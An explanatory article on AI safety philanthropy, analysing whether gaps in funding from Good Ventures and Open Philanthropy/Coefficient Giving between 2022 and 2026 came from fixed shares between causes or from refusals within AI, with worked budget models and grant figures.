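# Why AI safety has had funding gaps: fixed shares between causes or refusals within AI

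## Who pays for AI safety work and what counts as a funding gap

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accidents or systems pursuing goals their developers never intended. AI companies and a few governments pay for some of this work. Much of the rest happens in independent research groups, universities, think tanks and training programmes, which depend on donations. The largest share of those donations has come from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

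Between 2022 and 2026, some AI safety projects with serious supporters failed to get funding, even though the couple still had plenty of money to give. Explaining why requires knowing who decides where the money goes and what is meant by a "gap", since people in the field use the word for several different situations.

### Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving

Moskovitz and Tuna give through their foundation, Good Ventures. They have given away more than $5 billion through it, and it has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna from Stanford PACS, the university's philanthropy centre. Good Ventures says on its website that it relies on two partners for research and advice. GiveWell evaluates charities, mostly in global health. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, covers about a dozen causes, including AI safety.

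Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Tuna chairs it and Alexander Berger is its chief executive. The separation from Good Ventures was deliberate. When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, it explained that it had always meant to advise other donors too, once it could handle Good Ventures' giving at scale (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It has started to do so, and over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025 came from donors other than Good Ventures (Berger, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient Giving, 2026).

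Coefficient Giving's staff find a project, investigate it and send a formal recommendation to an entity that holds money. According to Coefficient Giving, that entity then does its own legal checks and follows its own approval process before deciding whether to pay. Good Ventures is the most important of these entities. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* also lists donor-advised funds, a public charity and an "action fund", a type of American non-profit that has more freedom to lobby.

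Berger (2024) wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Open Philanthropy recommends grants but is not a foundation and does not ultimately control Tuna and Moskovitz's money. Berger added that the couple had become more involved, so some decisions that staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's views.

A project can go unfunded because staff choose not to recommend it or because Good Ventures turns the recommendation down. Applicants often cannot tell which happened. The first can also result from the second, because a programme officer who expects Good Ventures to refuse has little reason to spend weeks on an investigation, and the project can then be dropped without Good Ventures having to refuse it.

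When Good Ventures refuses a project, Coefficient Giving can still take it to another of its donors, but it cannot simply move money around to fund it. Other donors supplied about 15% of what the organisation raised or directed in 2024, and Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, stressed that their money is not interchangeable with the rest because each donor has their own causes and limits.

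### The other donors

An outside donor here means any donor other than Good Ventures, including those Coefficient Giving advises. For comparison with the figures below, Coefficient Giving's published grants for AI safety came to roughly $400 million in 2025.

The FTX Future Fund was the most important outside donor at the start of the period. Sam Bankman-Fried financed it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and it supported many of the same groups as Open Philanthropy until the exchange collapsed in late 2022. Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to give tens of billions of dollars in the long run. Berger wrote that when the fund disappeared, the estimate of all future money for work on global catastrophic risks fell by more than half.

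Among those still active, Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and directed about $60 million in 2025, with much faster growth in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and gave about $35 million in 2025. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit with interests in AI and animal welfare, plans to donate about $100 million in 2026. It also worked with the smaller Astralis Foundation on *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis's call for proposals worth around $10 million. The call is for projects on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI development safer. Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt finance, put $10 million into a programme of mainly academic safety research.

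Several smaller funds specialise in speed or small sums. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors for urgent needs and has raised about $30 million in three years. Manifund, an online platform where individual "regrantors" make their own funding decisions in public, moved about $6 million in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, often to single researchers. Lightcone Commons, new in 2026, lets donors share evaluators and split a project's cost in proportion to what each gives in that round.

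Two much larger sources of money are only now becoming available. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give about $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes, including "AI resilience". The AI company Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026; it has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) names Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation as the two likely main channels for the new wealth. Nobody yet knows how much of it will reach AI safety, and nearly all of it comes too late to have filled a gap in 2023 or 2024.

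### Bar, marginal value and binding limits

A funder that wants to do as much good as possible needs a rule for when to stop. Open Philanthropy uses a funding bar, the lowest estimated good per dollar at which it will make a grant. It sets this bar as a number in its Global Health and Wellbeing (GHW) portfolio, and roughly doubled it after its assets fell in 2022. According to Berger, each dollar now has to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. That is about one extra year of healthy life for every $50.

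AI safety belongs to the other main portfolio, Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR), which has no such figure because a small drop in the probability of a catastrophe cannot be observed. Coefficient Giving says its staff instead rely on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking candidates against each other. GCR does have a funding bar, but it rests on judgement, so an outsider who insists that a rejected AI project was "above the bar" can rarely prove it.

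The bar for funding also changes over time. Open Philanthropy helped to buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, when FTX's commitments made money look abundant. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy raised its bar for grants on global catastrophic risks, and Berger later wrote that the same grant would no longer have cleared it.

Marginal value is the good that the next dollar in an area would do, and it normally falls as money comes in because the best projects get funded first. When it has no better data, Open Philanthropy assumes that total good grows with the logarithm of total funding. Marginal value is then inversely proportional to total funding, so halving a field's funding doubles the good the next dollar does. This is why the loss of FTX strengthened the case for giving to the GCR causes. It is also the basis for a second rule, which Berger sets out in Coefficient Giving's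 2025 letter: an extra dollar should do roughly the same good in any of the organisation's funds, and if it does not, money should move to the fund where it does more.

A hypothetical funder has a bar of 10 units of good per dollar and is considering five AI safety projects that cost $1 million each.

| Project | Good per dollar | No limit on AI | AI limit of $2 million | No limit, but the funder refuses B |
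|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | pays | pays | pays |
| B | 20 | pays | pays | does not pay |
| C | 14 | pays | does not pay | pays |
| D | 11 | pays | does not pay | pays |
| E | 6 | does not pay | does not pay | does not pay |

With no limit, the funder spends $4 million on AI and stops, since the next dollar would go to E and do only 6 units of good. A $5 million limit on AI spending would therefore not bind, because it would change nothing. A $2 million limit does bind, because it leaves C and D unfunded. The marginal value of AI money then stays at 14, well above the bar, and lifting the limit would double AI spending.

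In the last column, the funder has money to spare, but B still gets nothing. The next AI dollar is worth 6 for this funder, because only E is left, and 20 for a donor who is willing to pay for B.

### What people call a gap

Supporters of a project tend to speak of a funding gap whenever it lacks money. Sometimes the project is below the bar, like E, because the funder has looked at it and believes the money does more good elsewhere. The supporters may disagree, and they may be right, since the bar rests on judgement, but the funder is applying its own rule as intended.

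Sometimes a project goes unfunded because nobody has assessed it, even though it would meet the funder's standard. Finding, checking and approving grants takes staff time, or grantmaking capacity, and a funder can run short of that while it still has money to give. Berger conceded in 2024 that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly in its work on global catastrophic risks to take up all the opportunities created by the new attention to AI.

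Funders also sometimes refuse to pay for projects that clear the bar. When Good Ventures withdrew from a handful of sub-causes in June 2024, it told the affected grantees that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work". A funder that says this is not applying a bar that measures good per dollar.

A funding gap, in the strict sense, is work that would clear the funder's bar on its merits but does not get the money it could use well. Only unassessed and refused projects can count. If Tallinn or a Longview client pays for project B in full, Good Ventures' refusal changes who pays but leaves no gap. The damage from a refusal therefore depends on how much outside donors can give and what they want to fund, and for most of the period these donors were small next to Good Ventures.

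High spending does not prove that a funding gap has closed, either. Writing about global health, Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, acknowledges that so much money will lower the marginal value of GiveWell's grants, but still expects GiveWell to find far more highly cost-effective work than it can fund.

When a funder limits its spending on a whole cause, the resulting shortage can look like an ordinary judgement of quality to applicants, and perhaps to the programme officer. A funder with $2 million for AI and four good projects is more likely to raise its bar for AI until the money is enough, in this case to somewhere between 14 and 20, than to tell C and D that they are excellent but the budget has run out. It can then correctly tell them that they fell short of the AI bar, even though they would have cleared the bar it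 applies to its other causes.

### Two explanations and their remedies

One explanation for the gaps is that Moskovitz, Tuna and their advisers divide the money between causes before they compare projects. Under a cross-cause cap, AI safety may receive only a set share, however good its opportunities are, and the rest goes to global health or animal welfare. Good AI projects then go unfunded because the AI budget has run out.

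The rival explanation, subarea exclusion, is that the funder supports AI safety in general but declines to pay for certain kinds of work within it. The most commonly mentioned examples are right-leaning policy groups, political advocacy and the institutions of the rationalist community, a movement around the website LessWrong that took up AI risk early. On this account, these would get nothing from the AI budget even if it were ample.

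If a cap on AI spending causes the gap, a larger AI budget would fix it, and people can help by persuading Moskovitz and Tuna to give AI a larger share. A larger budget won't help project B if the funder's policy excludes it. B would then need a different donor or a change in that policy.

Both can operate at once, and removing only one still leaves some work unfunded. Suppose the funder in the example has a limit of $2 million and also refuses B, so it pays for A and C. If it drops the refusal but keeps the limit, it funds B instead of C, and total spending stays the same. If it lifts the limit but keeps the refusal, it funds D as well, but B still gets nothing.

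If funders cap their spending on AI safety, the weakest of the good projects go without money, whatever their subject. If funders instead exclude one type of project, they may turn down some of the best on offer.

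## How fixed shares between causes create a shortfall

A funder can cap AI safety spending without doubting AI safety. The cap can come from worldview diversification, a general policy in which the funder first divides its money between causes it finds hard to compare, then looks for the best grants within each. Open Philanthropy defended this policy in 2016, and Coefficient Giving still follows it.

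### Why divide the money at all

The reasoning comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former chief executive of Open Philanthropy. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), he defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. These beliefs may be about facts, morality, or how to reason when both are unclear.

How two causes compare can depend heavily on beliefs such as how much a chicken's life matters. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at food companies spare over 200 hens from cages for each dollar spent, while GiveWell's top charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Someone who values a year of a chicken's life as highly as a year of a human's would conclude that the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar. The campaigns are still 100 times better if a human counts for 100 times as much as a chicken,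 but worthless if chickens count for nothing. Hardly any plausible weight for chickens makes the two about equal. AI safety raises a similar problem, because its value compared with malaria nets depends on how much future generations count and how far one trusts forecasts of unprecedented catastrophes.

Karnofsky seriously considered having a funder back only its best guess, since a philanthropist who fails to do any good does not go bankrupt and has less reason than an investor to spread risk. But thoughtful people who knew all the arguments still disagreed, and he could imagine coming to favour any of several worldviews after more reflection. Returns also diminish. For AI risk and farm animal welfare, Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could probably pay for the best opportunities, and that beyond this "giving 10x as much would only accomplish about 2x as much". He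 was guessing about a much smaller field than today's.

In a footnote to *Worldview diversification*, Karnofsky considers a funder choosing between ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. Giving all ten the same sum produces 5 + 9 = 14 units of good. Giving everything to the best one produces only 5 × 2 = 10, because ten times the money does only twice as much good.

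A different split would do more good than either plan. If ten times the money does twice the good at every scale, the funder does best by giving about 53% to the leading worldview and about 5% to each of the others, which yields roughly 15.7 units. With that split, the next dollar does the same good wherever it goes. Diminishing returns therefore justify spreading money across causes, but they do not by themselves justify capping a cause while its next dollar would still do more good than a dollar elsewhere.

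### Who sets the shares, and how firmly

In a 2018 update on how it chooses between causes, Open Philanthropy proposed to divide its capital into "buckets", each guided by a different worldview. A long-termist bucket would fund whatever most improves civilisation's long-run prospects. Two near-termist buckets would fund work with earlier benefits. One would be based only on benefits to humans, and the other would also give significant weight to animals. AI safety belongs in the long-termist bucket, where it competes with causes such as preventing pandemics.

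Until then, Open Philanthropy had tried to hold all its grants to a single benchmark. Under the new method, staff compare a grant with the last dollar they would otherwise spend from the same bucket. An AI grant has to beat the weakest long-termist grant, but staff don't need to ask whether it also beats the weakest health grant. This is practical, because a specialist in AI usually knows little about malaria or hen welfare. But nobody routinely makes the comparison that would reveal a shortfall in one bucket.

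Staff advise on the shares but do not set them. Open Philanthropy planned to have interested staff write down their preferred splits, discuss their differences and summarise the results. Moskovitz and Tuna would then make the final decision. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, a shorter version for general readers, repeats this last point.

Open Philanthropy called the figures in its 2018 update tentative and expected to keep revising them, perhaps for more than ten years, and the update set no permanent ceiling for any cause. The most important figure was a minimum, since Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least 50% of all capital for long-termist giving. It also wanted about 10% for "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations, and at least $50 million a year each for policy work and scientific research, some of which could overlap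 with long-termist giving. Minimums for other causes imply a maximum for AI, because the shares must add up to 100%, but the published minimums alone would still allow AI a large share.

Open Philanthropy also described ways to direct money to unusually good opportunities. Under its "outlier opportunities" principle, a funder should give up a modest and ordinary amount of good by one worldview's standards to achieve a huge and unusual amount by another's. It also imagined deals between people with different worldviews, who might agree, for example, that long-termist work gets more money if the risk of civilisation collapsing within a century rises above some level, and less if it falls below another. Under a "fairness agreement", the funder honours a deal that these people would have made before learning which causes had the best opportunities. Open Philanthropy thought such agreements favoured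 long-termist giving because, if its views on AI were right, this was an unusually good time to influence the distant future.

Ajeya Cotra, who researched the split for Open Philanthropy, explained why such fairness agreements are hard to apply in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. Rewarding surprisingly good opportunities requires a baseline for what one should have expected, and no baseline is obviously correct. Cotra suggested that the agreements might govern perhaps a quarter of the money. By then, Open Philanthropy was also moving from three large buckets towards 10 or 20 smaller ones, which staff would compare partly on intangible qualities such as how soon they could see results. Coefficient Giving's current explainer, *Worldview Diversification*, lists four worldviews and gives no precise formula for balancing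 them.

Practical needs make the shares more rigid than the theory does. Open Philanthropy wanted fairly stable yearly budgets so that its specialists could plan, and it preferred to revisit the split only periodically and spread large changes over several years. That works well for causes that change slowly, but if good AI projects multiply within a year or two, the field can hit a funding limit that the funder would remove on reflection.

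### A model of a capped budget

Suppose that a funder has $1,000 million to divide between AI safety and everything else, and that it values the result as follows:

value = 3 ln(AI money) + 1 ln(other money)

Both sums are in millions of dollars. Open Philanthropy assumes a logarithm by default, and the 3 means that AI work is three times as valuable as other work at equal funding. The next million dollars does about 3 ÷ (AI money) units of good if spent on AI and 1 ÷ (other money) if spent elsewhere.

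The funder gets the most value by giving $750 million to AI and $250 million to the rest, because the next million would then add the same value, 0.004 units, in either place.

Now the funder caps AI at 50%, so each side gets $500 million. The next million is worth 0.006 units in AI, three times the 0.002 units it is worth elsewhere. AI loses 3 ln(750 ÷ 500), or about 1.22 units, and other causes gain ln(500 ÷ 250), or about 0.69, for a net loss of about 0.52 units. A funder without the cap could reach the same total value with about $877 million, so the cap has the same effect as losing about $123 million of the budget.

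The cost depends heavily on how far the cap lies below the best share.

| Cap on AI's share | AI money ($m) | Other money ($m) | Next AI dollar compared with next dollar elsewhere | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or higher | 750 | 250 | equal | 0 |
| 70% | 700 | 300 | 1.3 times | 0.02 |
| 60% | 600 | 400 | 2 times | 0.20 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 3 times | 0.52 |
| 25% | 250 | 750 | 9 times | 2.20 |

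A cap slightly below the best share barely reduces the funder's impact, which matters because nobody knows the best share precisely. A 70% cap does hold funding below the best share, but the loss is hardly noticeable, while a 25% cap reduces impact a great deal.

In this model, AI's best share is 75% whatever the size of the budget, so a funder with the right share could keep it fixed for years and lose nothing. A fixed share causes a loss when it is wrong or out of date. If AI and other work had once been equally valuable, with a 1 in place of the 3, an even split would have been ideal. Once AI's opportunities improved enough to raise the 1 to a 3, the same split would hold AI to 50% of the budget, below its best share of 75%.

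A larger budget does not remove the shortfall. If the total doubles to $2,000 million and the cap stays at 50%, AI gets twice as much money, but its next dollar is still worth three times as much as a dollar elsewhere. In 2026, Dalva objected in *Eric Dalva's quick takes* that Coefficient Giving's extra money for GiveWell would do more good in other areas, including AI. Someone replied that the funder had enough for both. In the model, both people could be right, because AI spending can rise alongside health spending and still be too low.

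Outside donors close only part of the shortfall unless they give a great deal. If they add $250 million to AI while the funder keeps its cap, AI's total returns to $750 million, but the next dollar there still does twice as much good as the next dollar elsewhere, because the funder has put $500 million into other causes. Outside donors would have to give AI $1,000 million, twice what the funder gives it, before the cap stopped binding. That would have been hard for them, since they were small compared with Good Ventures for most of the period.

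### What a binding cap predicts

Suppose AI safety consists of ten equally valuable subareas, such as technical research, policy work and training programmes, and each contributes 0.3 ln(its own money) to the total. The cap reduces what the funder gives each subarea from $75 million to $50 million, at which point another million in any of them adds 0.006 units. The funder has no reason to empty one subarea to protect another, because the last dollars taken from the first would have done far more good there than in the second. A subarea exclusion, by contrast, would leave one of the ten with no money.

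The even cut of a third comes from using a logarithmic curve and would not hold exactly in practice. If the subareas differ in value but all have logarithmic curves, each still loses a third. With other curves, a subarea full of middling projects loses more than one with a few excellent projects. In general, though, the shortage should appear throughout the field.

As with C and D in the earlier example, the projects that lose out are good but ordinary. In the model, the funder rejects any AI project that adds less than 0.006 units per million dollars but accepts projects in other causes that add just over 0.002, so a rejected AI project can be more than twice as good as a funded health project. We should therefore expect programme officers under a cap to tell many different kinds of applicants that the competition was too strong or the budget too small.

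They should also be spending everything they have. If a funder ends the year with unspent AI money and no plan to spend it on later AI grants, its cap did not limit its AI grants that year. Another test is how funding changes over time. If the funder raises the cap from 50% to 60%, each of the ten subareas gets $60 million instead of $50 million, and applicants across the field should notice. Funding should fall across the field when a large outside donor disappears, as FTX did, and the funder's share for AI stays the same.

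### Reasons to accept the loss

The figure of 0.52 is meaningful only to someone who accepts the 3 in the formula. Supporters of worldview diversification doubt that anyone can justify such a number, because it puts very different kinds of good on one scale.

Open Philanthropy showed the difficulty with humans and chickens, and the same arithmetic works here. Suppose a funder thinks AI work is equally likely to be three times or a third as valuable as other work, and decides to average the two. If it fixes the value of other work at 1, AI work averages (3 + 1/3) ÷ 2, or about 1.67, and AI should get $625 million of the $1,000 million. If it fixes the value of AI work at 1 instead, other work averages 1.67, and AI should get $375 million. The funder's beliefs are the same in both cases, so the $250 million difference comes only from the choice of unit.

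Coefficient Giving mostly responds by setting shares according to how credible it finds each worldview overall. It accepts that it will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard" and calls the underlying philosophical position controversial. This position is the strongest defence of a binding cap because, if it is right, no one can show by a neutral standard that the cap causes a loss. But it doesn't imply any particular share, so a funder who rejects the common scale can't show that 50% is right for AI or that it is too low.

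Committed long-termists would reject the model for a different reason. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that they may think the future is 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present. They would never spend the next dollar on people alive today, because even a small chance of helping the future, or saving the money for later, would look better. By their standards the right split is 1,000 to 0, so a 75% share for AI is already a compromise.

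There is also an argument from fairness, which Good Ventures compares to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree in advance to split any winnings. Karnofsky imagined people with different values agreeing, before they knew which of them would be rich, that whoever ended up with vastly more money would put some of it into what mattered most to the others. If ten times the money does only twice the good, the winner gives up at most about half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, and the others gain far more than they would have had. This is a good reason to give every plausible worldview a substantial sum, but a weaker reason to keep adding to one worldview's sum once its best opportunities are funded.

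Karnofsky also pointed to option value, the benefit of being able to change course later. A funder that has worked in several fields for years has staff, contacts and knowledge in each, so it can expand quickly if one proves most important. Keeping this option requires a lasting presence in each field, but not a fixed percentage of the budget. Karnofsky thought that a cause gained hugely from having one full-time staff member, with one to three others following it closely, and that adding more staff usually brought rapidly diminishing returns. In the model, other causes could probably keep that capacity on $250 million.

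### Value left between the buckets

Nuño Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, has made an objection to fixed shares that holds even if no common scale exists. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) considers a funder that gives each cause the same sum every year. Because opportunities vary from year to year, the funder implicitly trades one kind of good for another at changing rates. It could get more of both by moving money between the causes at the right times.

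Suppose that another $1 million would buy 6 units of risk reduction in AI this year but only 2 next year, while in global health it would buy 100 years of healthy life this year and 300 next year. A funder that moves $1 million from health to AI this year, and $1 million from AI to health next year, gains 4 units of risk reduction and 200 years of healthy life. Economists call this a Pareto improvement because at least one cause gains and neither loses. Nobody has to decide how many years of life a unit of risk reduction is worth.

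Lifting the model's cap within a single year, by contrast, gives AI 1.22 units and takes 0.69 from everything else, so someone who cares only about global health has good reason to object. Sempere's argument shows that a funder should let its buckets trade across time, but not that AI should get a larger share overall.

Sempere suggested either allowing trades between the buckets or estimating the value of work in every cause and moving money until the next dollar does equal good in each. Sempere preferred the second, which requires estimates that do not yet exist. Sempere described them as fairly advanced for global health, at an early stage for animal welfare and very rudimentary for speculative long-termist work, but thought that improving them would cost less than $10 million, which is little for a foundation with tens of billions. Open Philanthropy's 2018 method already allowed for deals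 between worldviews, so the objection applies mainly to a funder that describes such deals but never makes them.

Some replies to Sempere under the forum version of *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* defended steadier budgets. One commenter pointed out that animal welfare organisations could hardly survive if their total funding swung between $20 million and $300 million from year to year. Sempere agreed and suggested rebalancing every few years instead. Another commenter noted that the same waste occurs within a single worldview that gets a constant yearly sum, and that borrowing from that worldview's future budgets could avoid it.

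Borrowing between buckets is riskier. A funder might move money from farm animal welfare to the long-termist bucket, to be repaid once AI looks less alarming. If AI looks more alarming every year, the debt keeps growing and is never repaid. The commenter argued that separate buckets exist to protect animal welfare in case the people worried about AI are completely wrong, so the funder cannot rely on those same people to say when the loan should end. Those people could instead commit in advance to specific predictions about what would make them more or less alarmed, but someone would first have to work out those predictions.

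## Whether fixed shares have held AI safety spending down

How much Good Ventures gives to AI safety in a year depends on its total budget for all causes, the share of that budget open to AI, and the bar that AI projects have to clear. Suppose it plans to spend $800 million and allows up to 40% of that, or $320 million, to go to AI. If the projects that clear the bar cost less than $320 million in total, the bar limits spending. If they cost $400 million, the 40% cap leaves $80 million of good work unfunded.

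The funder could close that gap by raising AI's share to 50% or by raising its total budget to $1,000 million. AI gets $400 million either way, so an outsider has to look at funding for the other causes to tell which one the funder raised. That funding falls from $480 million to $400 million if AI's share goes up, but rises to $600 million if the total budget goes up.

The bar is not always a separate limit, though, since a funder with too little money for AI may simply raise it.

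### The fall in assets and the pause

Open Philanthropy's GCR grants grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, according to Berger. A tight cap on GCR's share would have prevented this unless total giving had grown about as fast. By the end of 2022, the portfolio, then called "longtermist", had received only about 30% of all the money Open Philanthropy had ever allocated, although in 2018 it had expected at least 50% of its capital to go to such work. The 50% was a long-run figure, so later giving could have made up the difference, but a portfolio this far below its expected minimum had probably not reached a cap.

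Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Moskovitz still held a lot of stock in Meta, Facebook's parent company. The assets had regained half of that loss by March 2024. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and that month Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments for AI safety, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It exempted urgent grants that seemed very likely to meet any new funding standard.

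Open Philanthropy paused because it did not know how high to set its new funding bar now that it had less money of its own, FTX was gone and more people were applying. The pause had ended by about the end of the year, and Open Philanthropy announced this in January 2023.

A funder with a smaller budget need not cut every cause equally. Berger argued that health opportunities cluster close to the bar, while GCR opportunities are more spread out, with some far above it and some far below. Suppose a funder raises the bar for both causes by 10%, and this eliminates 30 of every 100 health grants but only 5 of every 100 GCR grants. A funder that reasons this way lets GCR's share of spending rise when the funder's assets fall, whereas fixed shares would force it to shrink both portfolios in proportion.

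### A bar worked out from a budget

In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023) explained how Open Philanthropy chose the new bar. Team leads ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months by asking which of any two they would make if they could make only one. The ranking also included some grants from funders linked to FTX. Karnofsky merged the lists and divided the result into tiers.

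Staff separately estimated how much they could spend each year if the capital for longtermist work had to last 20 to 50 years. They planned conservatively and assumed that this work would get 30–50% of Open Philanthropy's money. After comparing the cost of several cut-offs, they decided to fund everything in the top four tiers. They would fund the fifth tier only under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate.

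Karnofsky estimated that about 55% of the money from those 18 months would have met the new standard. A commenter counted 142 longtermist grants in that period, worth about $235 million. If that count is right, roughly $106 million of those grants would not have met the standard.

Karnofsky would have preferred to estimate the value of each grant and use those estimates to set the bar, but past attempts had not produced numbers he trusted enough to act on. So the assumed share helped determine the bar. Open Philanthropy may have rejected some AI projects in 2023 that it would have accepted if it had planned on a 60% share.

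How quickly a funder uses up its capital matters about as much as the share it sets aside for AI safety. Here is what a hypothetical funder with $10 billion could spend each year if its investments earn 5% after inflation.

| Years until the capital runs out | Yearly spending on all causes ($m) | GCR at a 30% share ($m) | GCR at a 50% share ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,300 | 390 | 650 |
| 20 | 800 | 240 | 400 |
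| 50 | 550 | 165 | 275 |

Raising the share from 30% to 50% gives GCR two-thirds more money each year. Spending all the capital in 10 years instead of 20 gives it about 60% more each year with no change in the share.

The slow pace Open Philanthropy chose limited its spending more than the fixed share did, though the share influenced the bar. Karnofsky wrote that under the new bar, its longtermist spending could roughly double before it was on course to use up the capital in 20 years. The 20-year pace is about 8% of the initial capital a year, so Open Philanthropy was starting at about 4%, less than a 5% return would add. It planned to increase spending from there, but it could have spent far more on AI safety in 2023 without changing the share.

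Some readers objected to this. One commenter pointed to forecasts that AI would soon match human abilities and asked why Open Philanthropy did not plan to spend at least its AI money within 5 to 10 years. Another thought it made no sense to fund alignment research slowly over 50 years if such AI would arrive in 20. Someone replying on Open Philanthropy's behalf argued that extra money might be most useful in a "crunch time" shortly before transformative AI, when it would be clearer what to do, and that even a 10–25% chance of AI taking longer was some reason to hold money back. They added that faster spending could be justified if the projects below the bar were strong enough, but saw no sign in the ranking that they were.

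### The review of the split and the plan to double

At the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy began an internal review to advise Tuna and Moskovitz on how to divide money between GHW and GCR. Berger published the outcome in March 2024. The loss of FTX, the fall in assets and the rapid progress of AI had strengthened the case for GCR. Open Philanthropy would aim to roughly double its GCR spending over the next few years, but only if it found enough grants above the bar it had raised after FTX. It had also decided to cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million a year, its 2020 level.

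Under this condition, the bar was meant to limit spending. Berger did not want to increase the budget by accepting weaker grants, "at least right now". He estimated that the set of GCR opportunities above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year. At that rate it would double in about 21 months and reach 3.4 times its size in three years, so a plan to double spending could eventually have limited spending too. But Berger saw early signs that growth was slowing. If it stopped, Open Philanthropy would have to lower the GCR bar or move money to another portfolio, and it had not decided which.

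The split did move towards GCR. Coefficient Giving (2025), in *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026*, said its bar for health grants had risen by 2023 because of falling assets, better opportunities and "shifting allocations in our portfolio". So some health projects had lost money because more was going elsewhere.

GCR grantmaking hardly increased in 2023 despite GCR's larger share, because Open Philanthropy first had to hire people to make the grants. If the old share had been limiting AI safety spending, the larger share should have raised it fairly soon.

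The review delayed some work. In March 2023, Open Philanthropy was about to look for someone to lead its grantmaking on lead poisoning and other public health regulation, but it waited because nobody knew how much money the review would leave for health. Lead poisoning did not get its own budget for another six months. Berger later called the overall delay on lead a mistake. A funder that divides its money between causes can delay good projects while it decides on the shares, even if the final share is large enough to pay for them.

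### Too little spending in 2024

Open Philanthropy committed about $46 million to technical AI safety in 2024. In its next annual review, Berger wrote that this spending had been too slow because the organisation had trouble hiring senior staff and because disappointment with earlier grants had led it to underestimate what new ones could achieve. Neither reason involves how it divided money between causes, and a larger share for AI would not have helped a team that could not spend what it already had.

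Berger also said it was a central and open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster on the risks from AI. The answer depended partly on whether there were enough good projects to use the money quickly.

The technical team then more than tripled its giving, to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Coefficient Giving said in its March 2026 letter that a detailed call for proposals and a faster approval process had made much of this possible. When the team opened the call, it had aimed to give away at least $40 million. According to the letter, by early 2025 shortages of funding and talent had replaced a lack of useful research directions as the main obstacles to progress. But researchers can be short of money while their main funder has plenty, and this one found the extra $111 million within a year.

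Coefficient Giving still thought that AI safety as a whole had too little money. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limit climate change, which put AI safety's total at very roughly $450–750 million a year. This comparison is weak evidence of a shortfall, because the amount given to limit climate change does not show what another dollar would achieve in AI safety.

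Coefficient Giving also wrote that it could typically offer outside donors AI safety grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI grants. A cap on AI spending cannot explain that difference by itself, because the projects it excludes should be slightly worse than the last one funded, not several times better. Coefficient Giving attributed the difference partly to work that Good Ventures chose not to support and to groups that needed a wider range of donors.

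### What the spending figures count

The most complete figures come from *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, September 2026), which gives totals for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding". Fieldbuilding means bringing more people into the field through work such as training programmes and career support. The table compares these totals with those for technical AI safety alone and two other areas.

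| Area | 2024 ($m) | 2025 ($m) | 2026 ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 expected |
| Technical AI safety alone | 46 | 157 | no figure yet |
| Biosecurity | 30 | 65 | over 150 by September |
| GiveWell's recommendations | 87 | about 100 planned | 1,000 committed |

The broader series of AI safety funding grew about sixfold. Comparing the $46 million for 2024 with the $1 billion for 2026 mixes up the first two rows and wrongly suggests that funding grew more than twentyfold.

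If the larger totals include the $46 million and $157 million for technical research, everything else in the series grew by about 60% in 2025, from $122 million to $194 million, while technical research grew by about 240%. This uneven growth fits better with a change inside the technical team than with Good Ventures simply relaxing a cap on AI, which should have spread the extra money more evenly across the field.

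The series may leave out policy grants. Its description doesn't mention policy or governance, and a separate team handles policy grants. Coefficient Giving's published AI safety grants for 2025 add up to roughly $400 million, about $50 million more than the series' figure. Leaving out some policy work could explain that gap, but so could other differences in counting.

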